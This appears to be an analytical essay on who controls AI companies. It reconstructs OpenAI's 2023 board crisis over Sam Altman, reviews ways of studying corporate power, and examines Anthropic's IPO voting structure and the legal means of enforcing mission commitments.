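In the autumn of 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had six members, including Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. The other four were Toner, McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The nonprofit controlled the business, so a majority of its board could dismiss the chief executive. A majority was four votes, so removing Altman without his or Brockman's vote required all four of the other directors to agree.

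Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before the board acted (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He had thought it wasn't feasible until several directors left in quick succession and most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". A chief executive with allies on the board can therefore keep the job for a long time even if some senior colleagues want a change.

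At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make" the directors' discussions "disappear".

Under questioning, Sutskever admitted that he had not checked much of this material. One claim in the memo was that Altman had misrepresented a colleague's opinion about a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever hadn't spoken to the colleague and didn't know whether the review had taken place. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

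To check what two managers had told them about Altman, the directors would have had to interview more of the staff, and he would probably have found out. They chose secrecy, so they could not easily prove their case and few people were ready to defend it. Sutskever blamed the rushed process on the board's inexperience.

Altman disputes the accusation. He testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he was not trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

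### November 17 to 21

On Thursday, November 16, the four directors signed a document dismissing Altman and naming Murati interim chief executive. They told her that night.

At noon on Friday, the board told Altman on a video call that he was being removed, and it published its decision. The only reason it gave was that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Altman asked how he could help, according to Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, as described in 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026). Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had learned of the decision from Murati only 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. The board also removed Brockman as a director, and he and a few researchers resigned from the company within hours. At a staff meeting that afternoon, at least two employees asked Sutskever whether this was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover", Victor, Palazzolo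 and colleagues reported.

On Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman's team. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later confirmed an estimate that absorbing the team would cost about $25 billion, including the unvested shares that staff would give up by leaving. That was more than $30 million for each of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees.

The directors were also looking for alternatives. Sutskever recalled that on Saturday or Sunday they spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the idea, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

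OpenAI's executives warned the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner disagreed, saying in effect that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. A charity's director can defend that view, because the directors owed their duty to the mission rather than the business. But it gave employees who heard it another reason to doubt that the board would protect their jobs.

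On Sunday, the board said it "firmly stands by its decision" and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch. Murati had already used her position to rehire Altman, according to text messages described in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team, and Microsoft soon extended the offer to everyone at OpenAI.

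By Monday, OpenAI's employees were signing a letter in which they threatened to join the new Microsoft subsidiary. More than 750, about 97% of the staff, eventually signed. Murati's name was first, and Sutskever also signed.

Many of the signatories had a lot of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. If the company collapsed, those shares might become worthless.

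On Tuesday, Altman, the remaining directors and Microsoft negotiated over a new board. Altman asked Nadella and other Microsoft executives about possible members. GeekWire reported from an unredacted copy of the messages that Nadella opposed Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Late that night, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive.

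### The terms of Altman's return

Altman did not get everything he wanted. He and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and he had to accept an investigation into the events that led to his dismissal. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called Summers too risky and warned Altman, "Your future would be decided by Larry." Altman replied that he would accept Summers to save the company.

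Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Meyer (2023), in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, noted that Altman was returning under investigation. Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the investigation.

OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important stakeholders or letting Altman respond, and that they had not expected their decision to destabilize the company. Altman rejoined the board on the day the summary was published, less than four months after his return.

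The review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, as Stokel-Walker noted, but the two may be hard to separate. Sutskever's memo also accused Altman of creating an environment that was bad for developing AI safely, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), and some of the alleged dishonesty concerned OpenAI's safety procedures. Directors who don't trust what a chief executive tells them about safety have a safety problem even if no particular model worries them. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't see how the reviewers weighed this evidence.

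### Did management win?

One reading of the episode is that OpenAI's managers controlled the company and the board only appeared to. Altman's return and his messages with Murati support this reading. They exchanged 78 texts on Sunday night and Monday morning. He asked her whether it was time to send the staff letter to the board. Early on Monday, she told Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, that they were "close to having the board resign". The letter expressed what many employees wanted, but senior managers were helping to decide how to use it.

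The managers were divided, which weakens this reading. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) includes a message in which Scott traced the dismissal to growing disagreement between Sutskever and "his boss, Sam". Two of Altman's most senior colleagues had supplied most of the evidence against him. The directors could act only because these two managers gave them information, and they lost much of their support inside the company when both changed sides.

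Murati's role is hard to interpret. She testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, had asked the directors for fuller reasons, and had feared that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Toner testified that Murati would not tell her own team how much she had contributed to the decision. She said Murati was waiting to see how the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Both women had reasons to present themselves favorably, but they agree that Murati did not publicly defend the dismissal. That left the board without a respected manager who could explain it to the staff.

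Altman's brief removal also counts against the idea that he had complete control. Someone with complete control would not have lost the job or had to wait months to rejoin the board.

### Did the staff decide?

The timing is strong evidence that staff had power over the outcome. On Sunday the directors appointed Shear and showed no sign of giving in. By Tuesday night, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, the directors had agreed to Altman's return. Sutskever testified that he changed his mind because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. He called his support for Altman's return "a Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt.

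The directors still had legal control. Once Altman and Brockman were off the board, four directors remained, so Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could have outvoted Sutskever three to one. They could have kept Altman out indefinitely, but they might soon have had almost nobody left to run the company.

The 750 people who signed weren't necessarily all loyal to Altman. Some probably wanted to protect the share sale, and some may have signed because their colleagues had. According to a trial report carried by Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. She believed Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart.

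A threat of mass resignation can grow quickly. Employees have little reason to leave unless they expect most of their colleagues to go, in which case staying would mean working at a failing company. Each new signature on the employees' letter made a mass departure more likely. The same employees might have accepted a new chief executive if they had expected everyone else to.

The staff could overturn the board's decision, but they had little say in who joined the new board. A few people negotiated its membership, and nothing suggests that the employees chose Taylor or Summers. The employees' power was hard to use for anything except a single, simple demand.

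### How much did Microsoft decide?

Microsoft's job offer made the staff's threat to resign believable because they could keep working together under Altman at one of the few companies with enough computing power. Without the offer, they would have had to find jobs separately and might have lost their unvested shares. Microsoft also commented on candidates for the new board while Altman was negotiating. Nadella had suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the following year and still sits on both of OpenAI's boards.

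Microsoft did not know about the dismissal in advance and could not reverse it. Its investment gave it a veto over some major decisions, such as a merger, but not over the choice of chief executive. Nadella testified that hiring OpenAI's staff was "definitely not my preferred thing" and that he mainly wanted to stop them from going to competitors. He also said that Altman had started the discussion about directors and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. Microsoft had an interest in giving this account because it was a defendant in Musk's lawsuit, which a jury later decided in the defendants' favor. But the appointment of Summers over Smith's objection gives the account some support.

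The other investors also had an interest in Altman's return, but there is much less evidence that they affected the result. Microsoft had money, computing power and an urgent reason to keep the team together, so it mattered more than an investor who could only complain would have.

### Did the board use its power badly?

The directors may have had enough power to remove Altman but used it badly. They had no permanent successor ready, gave the public and the staff almost no explanation, and had not checked whether Murati would defend the decision. Sutskever didn't expect employees "to feel strongly either way". Nadella called the board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city" and said he never got a specific reason for it.

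The American supermarket chain Market Basket shows how preparation can help. In 2014 its board dismissed the chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas. Employees walked out, customers boycotted the stores, and the company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Demoulas returned after he and his sisters bought out the other side of the family for $1.6 billion. In *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, Laster (2026) found that Demoulas had led the walkout, although he had been careful not to give direct orders.

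By 2025 the company had different directors, who were also in conflict with Demoulas over his resistance to oversight. They wanted to avoid another walkout, so when they heard rumors that his lieutenants were planning one, they suspended him and key members of his team and hired a law firm to investigate. They dismissed him after mediation failed. Laster upheld their decision in April 2026.

OpenAI's board could have followed parts of this example. A suspension would have given it time to collect evidence, and an outside investigation might have reassured employees who suspected a coup. But Market Basket's directors were in a stronger position. The sisters who had put them on the board held a majority of the votes, whereas OpenAI's largest investor was helping Altman. And nobody was offering to hire Market Basket's 30,000 employees as a group and replace their shares.

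I think the staff's threat to leave was the most important reason Altman returned. Microsoft made that threat credible, and the board's mistakes made it much larger. A better-prepared board might have kept him out, but probably only if it had persuaded Murati and other senior managers to support the decision publicly. Because the board needed their support, these managers had a form of power over the outcome.

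Jesse Fried, the critic of Ben & Jerry's independent board, draws a harsher conclusion. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission", because Altman stayed while the directors and many researchers who cared most about safety left. His claim that Altman selected the current board himself overstates the evidence about 2023, when the departing directors and Altman bargained over the first new members and D'Angelo kept his seat. Fried's main point is better supported, that a failed attempt to use a legal power can leave its holders weaker than if they had never tried.

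### Would the staff do the same today?

OpenAI employees' finances could now make them either more or less willing to resign over a boardroom fight. In October 2025, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. People who have already sold shares can afford to resign over a principle, but they also have less to fear if the company is in trouble for a few weeks. Others are still waiting to sell. Because OpenAI has put off its public listing until 2027, they are in a position like that of employees in November 2023, when a boardroom fight threatened a share sale they were counting on.

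A rescue like Microsoft's would be much harder to pay for now. Microsoft estimated that matching employees' pay and unvested shares would cost $25 billion. If that cost had grown in proportion to OpenAI's value, which rose from $86 billion to $852 billion, it would now be about $250 billion. The real figure depends on how many shares have vested since, but few companies could make that offer over a weekend. Competitors could still hire the most valuable researchers, and losing a few dozen of them might be enough to frighten a board.

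OpenAI also has several thousand employees now, most of whom joined after 2023. They are less likely to know Altman personally, and it is harder to get 97% of a large company to sign anything in a few days. In 2026, 394 employees signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier*. That is a large number for a statement about AI development, but a much smaller share of the workforce than signed the 2023 letter, and the petition's signers didn't threaten to resign.

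Some of the people who gave the old board its information have left OpenAI. Sutskever left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded its team for controlling very powerful AI soon afterward. Murati left later that year. Campbell testified that when OpenAI eliminated its long-term safety teams, about half of her team left the company instead of taking other jobs there. These departures probably make it harder for a board to build a case against Altman, which makes another staff revolt in his favor less necessary.

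A dispute in October 2026 may have made employees more cautious about speaking up. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", as AP reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety and Security Committee and two other groups. They denied leaking information to the press and said their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI defended the dismissals in an internal memo and a public statement, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

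Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether the dismissals were justified. Even if they were, the directors will know less if employees become less willing to raise concerns. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a fall in *E* from 0.2 to 0.1 would raise the share of decisions that follow the manager's proposal from 72% to 81%.

Anthropic's board could face a similar revolt if the directors elected by the Trust dismissed Dario Amodei. The other co-founders and much of the staff might threaten to leave with him, and competitors would gladly hire them. But employees who care about safety might support the board if it gave them a convincing safety reason for the dismissal, and would be less likely to do so if it said only that he had not been candid.

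## How scholars and journalists find out who controls

Political scientists argued for decades about how to find out who runs a city. A city's charter puts a mayor and a council in charge, but people who hold no office may get their way more often. Anyone studying who controls OpenAI or Anthropic faces much the same problem.

### Three ways to study power in a city

In *Community Power Structure* (1953), the sociologist Floyd Hunter studied Atlanta by asking people who they thought was powerful. He collected the names of more than 175 people prominent in business, government, civic groups and high society. A panel of 14 people who knew the city helped him cut the list to 40, and he interviewed most of those 40. He concluded that a small group, mainly businessmen, set the city's policy and that officials largely carried it out.

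Hunter's method can find powerful people who hold no office, but it measures reputation. People asked to name a city's leaders will name some even if nobody is in charge, and they may only be repeating what they have read. Journalists make similar lists of a company's most powerful people, as Pasricha did in *The People With Power at AI Pioneer Anthropic*. These lists help a researcher decide whom to interview. Reputation can also be a source of power. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees had more reason to sign the letter supporting Sam Altman if they expected him to win.

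To find out who held power in New Haven, Connecticut, the political scientist Robert Dahl studied actual decisions. For *Who Governs?* (1961), he reconstructed disputes over urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations, and recorded whose proposals succeeded and who blocked other people's. He found that different people were influential on each subject, and that Mayor Richard Lee was one of the few with influence on more than one.

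The results of this method depend on which decisions the researcher picks and when the account begins. In *Who Really Rules?* (1978), the sociologist G. William Domhoff re-examined the New Haven records and argued that business leaders and Yale University had shaped the redevelopment plans before Lee took them up. AI companies also provide few disputes to study. OpenAI's public record includes one dismissal of a chief executive and two formal requests to delay models. A researcher who starts the account of that dismissal with the board's announcement would miss the year or more in which Ilya Sutskever considered removing Altman but thought the board was too friendly to him.

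Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that Dahl could see only the issues that reached a decision. People can also use power to keep an awkward question from coming up. In one of their examples, a professor plans to attack a university policy at a faculty meeting but says nothing when the time comes. Nobody votes on the policy, so someone studying votes would miss the professor's defeat.

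OpenAI's directors were in a similar position when they learned from Twitter that the company had released ChatGPT, a decision they had never debated. Managers could bypass the Safety and Security Committee in the same way by classifying a risky technique as ordinary engineering.

It is hard to prove why something didn't happen, and a critic can claim that almost any missing debate was suppressed. Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) partly solved this problem by comparing two neighboring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed a clean air law in 1949, but Gary didn't until 1962. Gary depended on a single employer, US Steel, and Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power had kept the subject off the agenda even though it did little openly. A researcher could compare AI companies the same way, by checking which releases each one brings to its board,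 but the companies don't publish their board agendas.

### Charters and securities filings

A charter is the best evidence of legal control because it creates the rights it describes. The documents a company files before selling shares to the public are also fairly reliable on facts, since investors can sue over false statements in them.

The most common mistake is to treat one document as complete. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its registration statement, but Rijo found large parts of the commercial contracts blacked out. Securities rules let a company leave out terms it treats as confidential if they are not material to investors. Anthropic withheld the revenue targets that Google can attach to $30 billion of funding and the amounts of computing capacity that determine Amazon's payments. A reader can tell that Google's money is conditional, but not whether a three-month delay to a model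 would make Anthropic miss a target.

Summaries of contracts can also mislead. Rijo reports that Amazon caps its stake in Anthropic at 12%, but Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7% after the share sale. Both figures could be right if the cap excludes some of Amazon's shares. A reader would have to read the clause itself to find out.

Warnings to investors need a different kind of caution, because lawyers write them partly to prevent lawsuits. Anthropic warned that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests", according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post based on an early copy of the document. The warning doesn't mean the company expects to make many such decisions. Mowshowitz read the final version closely and thought Anthropic was playing down its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company.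 So the document could make the company look either more or less committed to its mission than it is.

### Board seats and financial interests

Researchers often map who sits on which board, who put them there and what else they own. Combining two sources can reveal facts that neither gives alone. KSL names Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell as the members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee. According to loops, the Trust elected both of them, although for Liddell this is an inference. If that inference is right, the Trust chose every member of the board committee most concerned with dangerous models.

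Mapping financial ties, such as Altman's stakes in OpenAI's suppliers, can show that a director has a reason to favor a deal, but not that the director acted on it.

In *Broken Ties* (1983), the sociologist Donald Palmer tested whether ties between boards matter by looking at large American companies that had shared a director until that person died or retired. If the companies had been using the director to coordinate, they should have appointed another shared director. Most did not, which suggests that many of these ties had never been very important. A scholar or journalist could apply the same test to OpenAI when a director with links to a supplier or customer leaves. If the next director came from the same firm, the link would look deliberate.

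### Testimony and interviews

Most of what outsiders know about private dealings at OpenAI comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit. It produced Altman's messages with Mira Murati, details of Altman's investments, and Zico Kolter's account of the delays the Safety and Security Committee had requested. Witnesses testify under oath, and the other side's lawyers can confront them with what they wrote at the time.

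But lawyers collect evidence to win a case. Musk's lawyers had little reason to establish which models the committee had delayed or for how long, so Kolter's testimony omits the details that someone studying control would most want to know. An oath also doesn't make secondhand information reliable. Sutskever's memo about Altman sounded authoritative until Sutskever admitted under questioning that he had not checked much of it.

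No lawsuit has exposed comparable messages about Anthropic's Trust. OpenAI's leaders may seem more divided than Anthropic's partly because the public has read more of their messages.

Interviews can reveal habits that never appear in a contract. Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that the trustees often attend meetings of Anthropic's board, advise on policy and safety, and earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Trustees who regularly attend board meetings can learn of plans they wouldn't have known to ask about, which partly makes up for not being directors. But a trustee who values the pay has a reason to avoid a fight that might end the Trust.

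These details came from one anonymous person, though, and anonymous sources choose what to reveal. A reporter can partly correct for this by talking to people who want different outcomes, but outsiders usually can't tell how thoroughly the reporter did so.

### Scorecards and historical comparisons

The campaign Not For Private Gain scored OpenAI against its own promises by counting 20 concessions in the restructuring agreements and looking for public evidence that the company had honored them. This method is good for finding gaps, such as the lack of any known staff to help the Safety and Security Committee. But a company may keep a promise without publishing evidence of it, so one that publishes a weak policy can score better than one that keeps a strong policy private.

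The scores also go out of date. Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review criticized OpenAI for lacking a second director who served only on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano that month. *OpenAI Report Card* still faulted the company for missing "the intent" of the requirement. Whether OpenAI missed the intent depends on what the attorneys general hoped a second director would achieve, which a scorecard can't measure.

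Historical cases can show how legal rights work when they are contested. In 2002, the trustees of a charitable trust for a school in Pennsylvania decided to sell the chocolate maker Hershey. The trust had about 77% of the votes, enough to overrule every other shareholder, but local people objected, the state's attorney general obtained an injunction, and the trustees gave up. In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), the law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated from Hershey's share price movements that blocking the sale had cost shareholders about $2.7 billion.

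Hershey is a reason not to assume that the OpenAI Foundation could sell OpenAI Group if its board wanted to. The case is less useful for understanding safety decisions, because a sale takes months, which gives opponents time to organize, while a company can release a model in a day. Ben & Jerry's, Jesse Fried's main example of a mission guardian that harmed investors, has a similar limitation. There are so few companies of this kind that the choice of example can determine the conclusion.

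### How well reporters and charter readers predicted Anthropic's structure

Anthropic's share sale offers a rare chance to check these methods. Reporters described the founders' planned voting rights in August and September 2026, and the company published the actual terms on October 26.

| Question | Reports before the filing | What Anthropic filed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would the founders get extra votes? | In August, Weinberg and Pau said yes but did not know how many. In September, The Information reported "collective voting control in most corporate matters" | One Class F share with 50.1% of general votes |
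| Who would direct those votes? | A majority of the seven founders, according to Reuters | The same, with an added rule for deadlocks |
| Would the Trust keep its power over the board? | Yes, according to Weinberg and Pau | Yes, it elects a majority of directors |
| Would business partners have votes? | "Minimal" rights, according to Reuters | None, except where the law requires them |

The reporters were right about the main point more than two months before the filing, but less accurate about form and timing. Weinberg and Pau expected the founders to hold shares with extra votes, but the founders' own shares carry ordinary votes, and their company holds the special one. The article also said the sale could come as soon as late September, but trading began on November 19, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

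The September reports were more precise because Reuters had seen a copy of the filing, but some important details came out only in October. Lichtenberg explained the deadlock rule and the point at which the Class F share disappears. KSL described the board's later move to three-year terms and a provision that applies if the Class T share ends up with someone not bound by Anthropic's mission. The directors would then still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

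On October 7, loops could tell from the charter who elected most of the directors and who would break a tie, and could infer that any way to dismantle the Trust must be in the trust agreement.

The charter could not show the founders' special share because Anthropic had not yet created it. loops knew about the plan only from press reports, and correctly expected another amendment just before the sale. Without those reports, a reader would have had an accurate picture of the current structure but would not have known it was about to change. The charter also could not show what the trust agreement said, or whether a separate voting agreement restricted the Trust's choice of directors.

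A yes or no doesn't describe the founders' control well. Dario and Daniela Amodei got two of the seven votes in a company that dominates shareholder votes but can't choose most of the board. Before the filing, PitchBook's financial analysts had treated the question too simply, listing founder control as one of several "binary unknowns" that the filing would resolve.

### What legal scholars conclude

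Legal scholars mostly combine close reading of a company's structure with arguments about incentives. In *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (2024), Ellen Aprill, Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz examined OpenAI under charity and tax law. A charity can own a profit-making business, but it has to stay in control if the business is to serve the charity's mission. They found that OpenAI's original structure was designed to keep the nonprofit in control, but that Altman's return raised doubts about how much control it had in practice. This approach is good at establishing what directors must and may do, but it can't predict what they will do when their staff threaten to leave.

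Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School drew on the same events in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), where he compared the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic and considered how investors, employees and directors would respond to them. He concluded that unusual governance alone can't be relied on to keep AI safe, because taking power from shareholders doesn't remove the pressure to make money.

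*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a student note published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, applies an idea from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales to OpenAI and Anthropic. Hart and Zingales used "amoral drift" to describe the tendency of companies with social aims to slide toward pure profit-seeking. The note argues that investors and skilled employees have enough power to pull both companies in that direction despite their legal structures.

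These arguments rest heavily on one crisis, which weakens them. The directors who dismissed Altman made avoidable mistakes, so their defeat is limited evidence about what a well-prepared board could do. Anthropic's Trust had not yet gained its board majority when Tallarita's article and the note appeared.

In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), Tallarita, Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel also examined more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms, in states whose laws allowed directors to consider employees and communities as well as shareholders. The directors won gains for shareholders and often for executives and themselves, but negotiated very little protection for anyone else. This study of decisions is close to Dahl's method, and it supports the worry that directors who are allowed to consider other groups will not do so unless someone makes them. The finding may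 not fully apply to PBCs, whose directors are required to balance interests. There are also far too few AI companies for a study of this kind.

Scholars have begun to examine Anthropic's filing. Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, interviewed Tallarita about the company's share classes and what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts with profit. Fried and Idan Reiter consider the same structure from the investors' side and have nearly the opposite worry, that a guardian with no money at stake will be too powerful. Both worries could be justified at different times, since a guardian might give way to management for years and then make one very expensive decision.

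### Documents that remain unpublished

The Trust agreement was the most important missing document until Anthropic filed it in October. The investors' rights agreement, which loops had also listed as secret, is now public too. Readers can check the terms against Mowshowitz's view that founders and employees can together overrule the Trust.

Other documents would answer questions that no amount of reading can settle at present.

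| Company | Unpublished document | What it would settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Contract giving the Safety and Security Committee its right of approval | What counts as a safety and security issue, and whether managers must wait for consent before a release |
| OpenAI | Foundation board's written consent on the committee's authority | Whether the committee can stop an internal test as well as a release |
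| OpenAI | Committee's records of its two requests for delay | How long the delays lasted and whether management objected |
| OpenAI | Agreement on support for the Foundation | How much staff and technical access the committee can demand |
| OpenAI | Conflict policies and decisions on directors' independence | Whether directors with stakes in suppliers take part in decisions about them |
| OpenAI | Full agreement with Microsoft | Whether Microsoft can obtain a model whose release the committee has halted |
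| Anthropic | Voting agreement from before the share sale | Whether the Trust had promised to choose directors in a particular way |
| Anthropic | Blacked-out terms of the Google and Amazon contracts | How much funding a delayed model could cost |
| Anthropic | Minutes of the trustees' meetings | Whether the trustees have ever opposed management, and what happened |

The voting agreement may no longer matter. Companies commonly end such agreements when they go public, and Rijo's list of exhibits doesn't include one by that name, though it does include a stockholders' agreement. The trustees' minutes may never be released, because the Trust, as loops found, doesn't have to make public filings.

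The contract on the committee's approval right would be the most useful of these documents, and OpenAI could probably publish it without revealing anything about its technology.

The restructuring agreements also require OpenAI Group to publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission, with the first due soon after the end of October 2026. The campaign Not For Private Gain wants the report to include several of these details. It also wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N rights and the committee's contract will still apply after a public share sale. Anthropic created its founders' special share for its own public share sale, so a structure that has been stable for a year can change quickly before a listing.

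### A procedure for any developer

A reader can use the same four steps for any AI company:

1. **Name the decision.** "Who controls the company?" is too broad. Ask who can release a model, dismiss the chief executive, sell the business or change a safety policy, since the answers may differ.
2. **List who can make or block it.** Start with the charter and contracts. Then add anyone who could make the decision unworkable by leaving, withholding money or computing, or keeping information from the people who decide.
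3. **See who can replace those people.** Find out how long a replacement would take and whether the decision could wait. If the same people appear on both lists, the power to replace them is a weak check.
4. **Look for a dispute that tested it.** The best cases are those in which people with power wanted different things and one side clearly lost. If there are none, check whether the question ever reached the people entitled to decide it.

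Meta's managers set its policies on children's safety, the board could overrule the managers, and Mark Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace the board. After three steps, Zuckerberg therefore appears to control these policies. The fourth step mostly confirms this, since the company resisted activist shareholders who tried for years to raise the subject at annual meetings. But although Zuckerberg could outvote every other shareholder, his votes could not dispose of claims from outside the company. In August 2026, according to Reuters, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety.

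## Why it matters who controls: duties, lawsuits and public oversight

Mark Zuckerberg's votes could not protect Meta from legal claims by people outside the company. Outsiders have far fewer legal options when they complain that an AI company has neglected its mission. Only a few people can sue over that, and they often can't sue whoever made the decision.

Duties and power can belong to different people. Anthropic's trustees must pursue the Trust's purpose, but they have no known right to block the release of a dangerous model, so their duty may not affect whether it is released. The co-founders' company has power without a similar duty. Delaware law generally lets shareholders vote in their own interest, so the founders can use their 50.1% of general votes to block a merger without showing that this benefits anyone else, unless their agreement limits how they vote.

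### What attorneys general can enforce

The OpenAI Foundation's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but courts would not let people sue to enforce it just because they are among its beneficiaries. State attorneys general instead enforce the charity's duties on the public's behalf. They can also enforce the 20 specific promises in the restructuring agreements, which is easier because they only have to prove that OpenAI broke one.

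The agreements also help the attorneys general monitor OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI Group's senior executives must be available to meet them at least quarterly, and members of the Foundation board's mission and strategy committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the Foundation's rights. That is little time to assess a deal worth billions of dollars, but enough to ask a court to stop it. The attorneys general can also hire experts at OpenAI's expense to evaluate the transaction.

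These rights protect the company's structure better than they protect safety. If the Safety and Security Committee allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons, an attorney general could in principle intervene. But the notice rule does not cover releases, so the attorney general would probably learn about the model at the same time as the public. Judges are also reluctant to overrule directors who considered the evidence but reached the wrong conclusion.

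Not For Private Gain (2025), a letter written before OpenAI's restructuring, warned that attorneys general have no direct authority over a PBC whose board puts profit ahead of its purpose, short of criminal activity. OpenAI Group is an exception because of its promises in the agreements. Anthropic has made no comparable agreement and did not set up its Trust as a charity, so no attorney general has an obvious right to supervise the trustees. Morley and colleagues wrote that the original trust agreement could be enforced by Anthropic itself or by groups of stockholders who had owned enough of the company for long enough. If that is still true, only the company and investors that the trustees are meant to check can sue them for neglecting the public.

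Nobody can force an attorney general to act. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said in 2025 that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", but neither Delaware nor California is known to have sued OpenAI over the agreements. In July 2026 Bracy and Aguilar wrote that California's attorney general had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI in response to a public records request. They did not report its subject. California agencies can withhold records that belong to an investigation, so the office may have been calling its routine monitoring of the agreements an investigation.

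### What shareholders can enforce

Shareholders can sue a PBC's directors for failing to balance the interests they are supposed to consider, but section 367 of Delaware's corporation law sets a minimum stake. At a private company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares. At a listed company, they must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

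Shareholders need a combined 2% of OpenAI to sue. At the company's March 2026 value, that stake is worth about $17 billion, so only the Foundation, Microsoft and a few other investors could sue without forming a large group. Anthropic's shareholders faced a similar barrier until November 2026. Now that the company is listed, they need only $2 million of stock, roughly a millionth of the company.

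Anthropic's Trust was created to protect the company's mission, but under this rule it could not sue on the strength of its single Class T share, which is far less than 2% of the stock and has no market value. It would have to replace directors instead. Each co-founder could sue, since each owns stock worth about $20 billion.

Winning such a case would be hard. Under section 365, directors meet their balancing duty if their decision was informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that studied a model's risks and released it anyway would almost always meet this standard. Not For Private Gain found that, as of May 2025, shareholders had never enforced a PBC's mission in any reported case under the Delaware law, which was then more than a decade old. Shareholders have little reason to sue, because they would pay for the lawyers and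 winning might reduce the value of their shares.

Members of the public cannot bring this kind of case. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to someone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Someone injured by an AI product can sue the company for damages, but only after the injury.

Shareholders have a better chance in court against a controlling stockholder that enriches itself at their expense, because the stockholder may have to show that the deal was fair. But the 2025 amendments to Delaware law protect controlling stockholders from damages for carelessness alone, so investors could not recover money from the Foundation or the Trust just because it had carelessly chosen bad directors.

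### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

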